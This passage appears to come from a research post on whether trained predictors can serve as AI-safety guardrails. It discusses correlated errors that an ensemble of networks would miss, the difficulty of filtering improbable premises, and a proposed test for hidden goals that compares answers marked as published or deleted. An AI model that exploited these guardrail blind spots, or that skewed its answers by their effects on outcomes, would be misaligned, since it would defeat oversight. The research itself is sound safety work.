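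Networks can also fall short of the optimum on their own training distribution, even when that optimum is unique. The PFNs disagreed on synthetic tables from their prior, so at least some of their predictions there must differ from the single best answer. In the regression experiments, transformers trained on long task lists stayed close to ridge regression, although the memorizing predictor had a lower loss.

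Some evidence suggests that broader training and more compute would shrink these gaps. Input noise made the 100 networks more consistent, pretraining on one kind of wave sum greatly improved predictions for others, and larger PFNs disagreed less. But disagreement flattened, which suggests that more of the same data may help only slowly. Developers could instead concentrate pretraining on questions that are rare in the prior but matter for safety, though they would need to know what kinds of questions those are.

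Rejecting improbable questions is hard because any detailed premise is improbable. Every sequence of 100 fair coin flips, even one that looks ordinary, has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. A useful filter would have to compare each premise with others of similar length and detail. It would also have to avoid rejecting too many new situations, since a guardrail is especially useful when another AI proposes something unfamiliar.

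Disagreement between separately trained predictors could provide another warning. A guardrail might block an action if any of several networks estimated a high risk of harm. This would catch many arbitrary answers like those the 100 networks gave, but not an error that all the networks share.

Shared errors also matter for the 2026 argument. The same weights produce all of a network's answers, so its errors on related questions can be strongly correlated. If ten wrong answers each had a probability of 1%, the chance of getting all ten would be one in 10²⁰ if they were independent, but could be much higher if they were correlated. Ordinary generalization can produce many related errors at once, as it did when transformers trained on a small cap of the sphere failed across most of the region outside it. These experiments can't show whether such errors would tend to underestimate harm, so they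 don't provide an estimate of R or C.

### Undetermined answers are not evidence of goals

None of these experiments tested for goals. They show that training leaves some answers undetermined and that networks differ in how they answer in those cases. A hidden goal would have to make a network select answers because of their effects on the world. The 100 networks had no way to affect anything, and random starting weights are enough to explain their differences. Agreement wouldn't rule out hidden goals either, because networks trained on similar data could all learn the same one.

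A direct test would need predictions that can influence outcomes. Researchers could train many predictors on a simulated world with a known posterior, then ask each question twice, once saying that the answer will be published and once that it will be deleted. The correct answers may differ between the two versions because publication can affect the outcome. Errors that consistently favor one outcome when the answer will be published, but not when it will be deleted, would be a sign of a goal.
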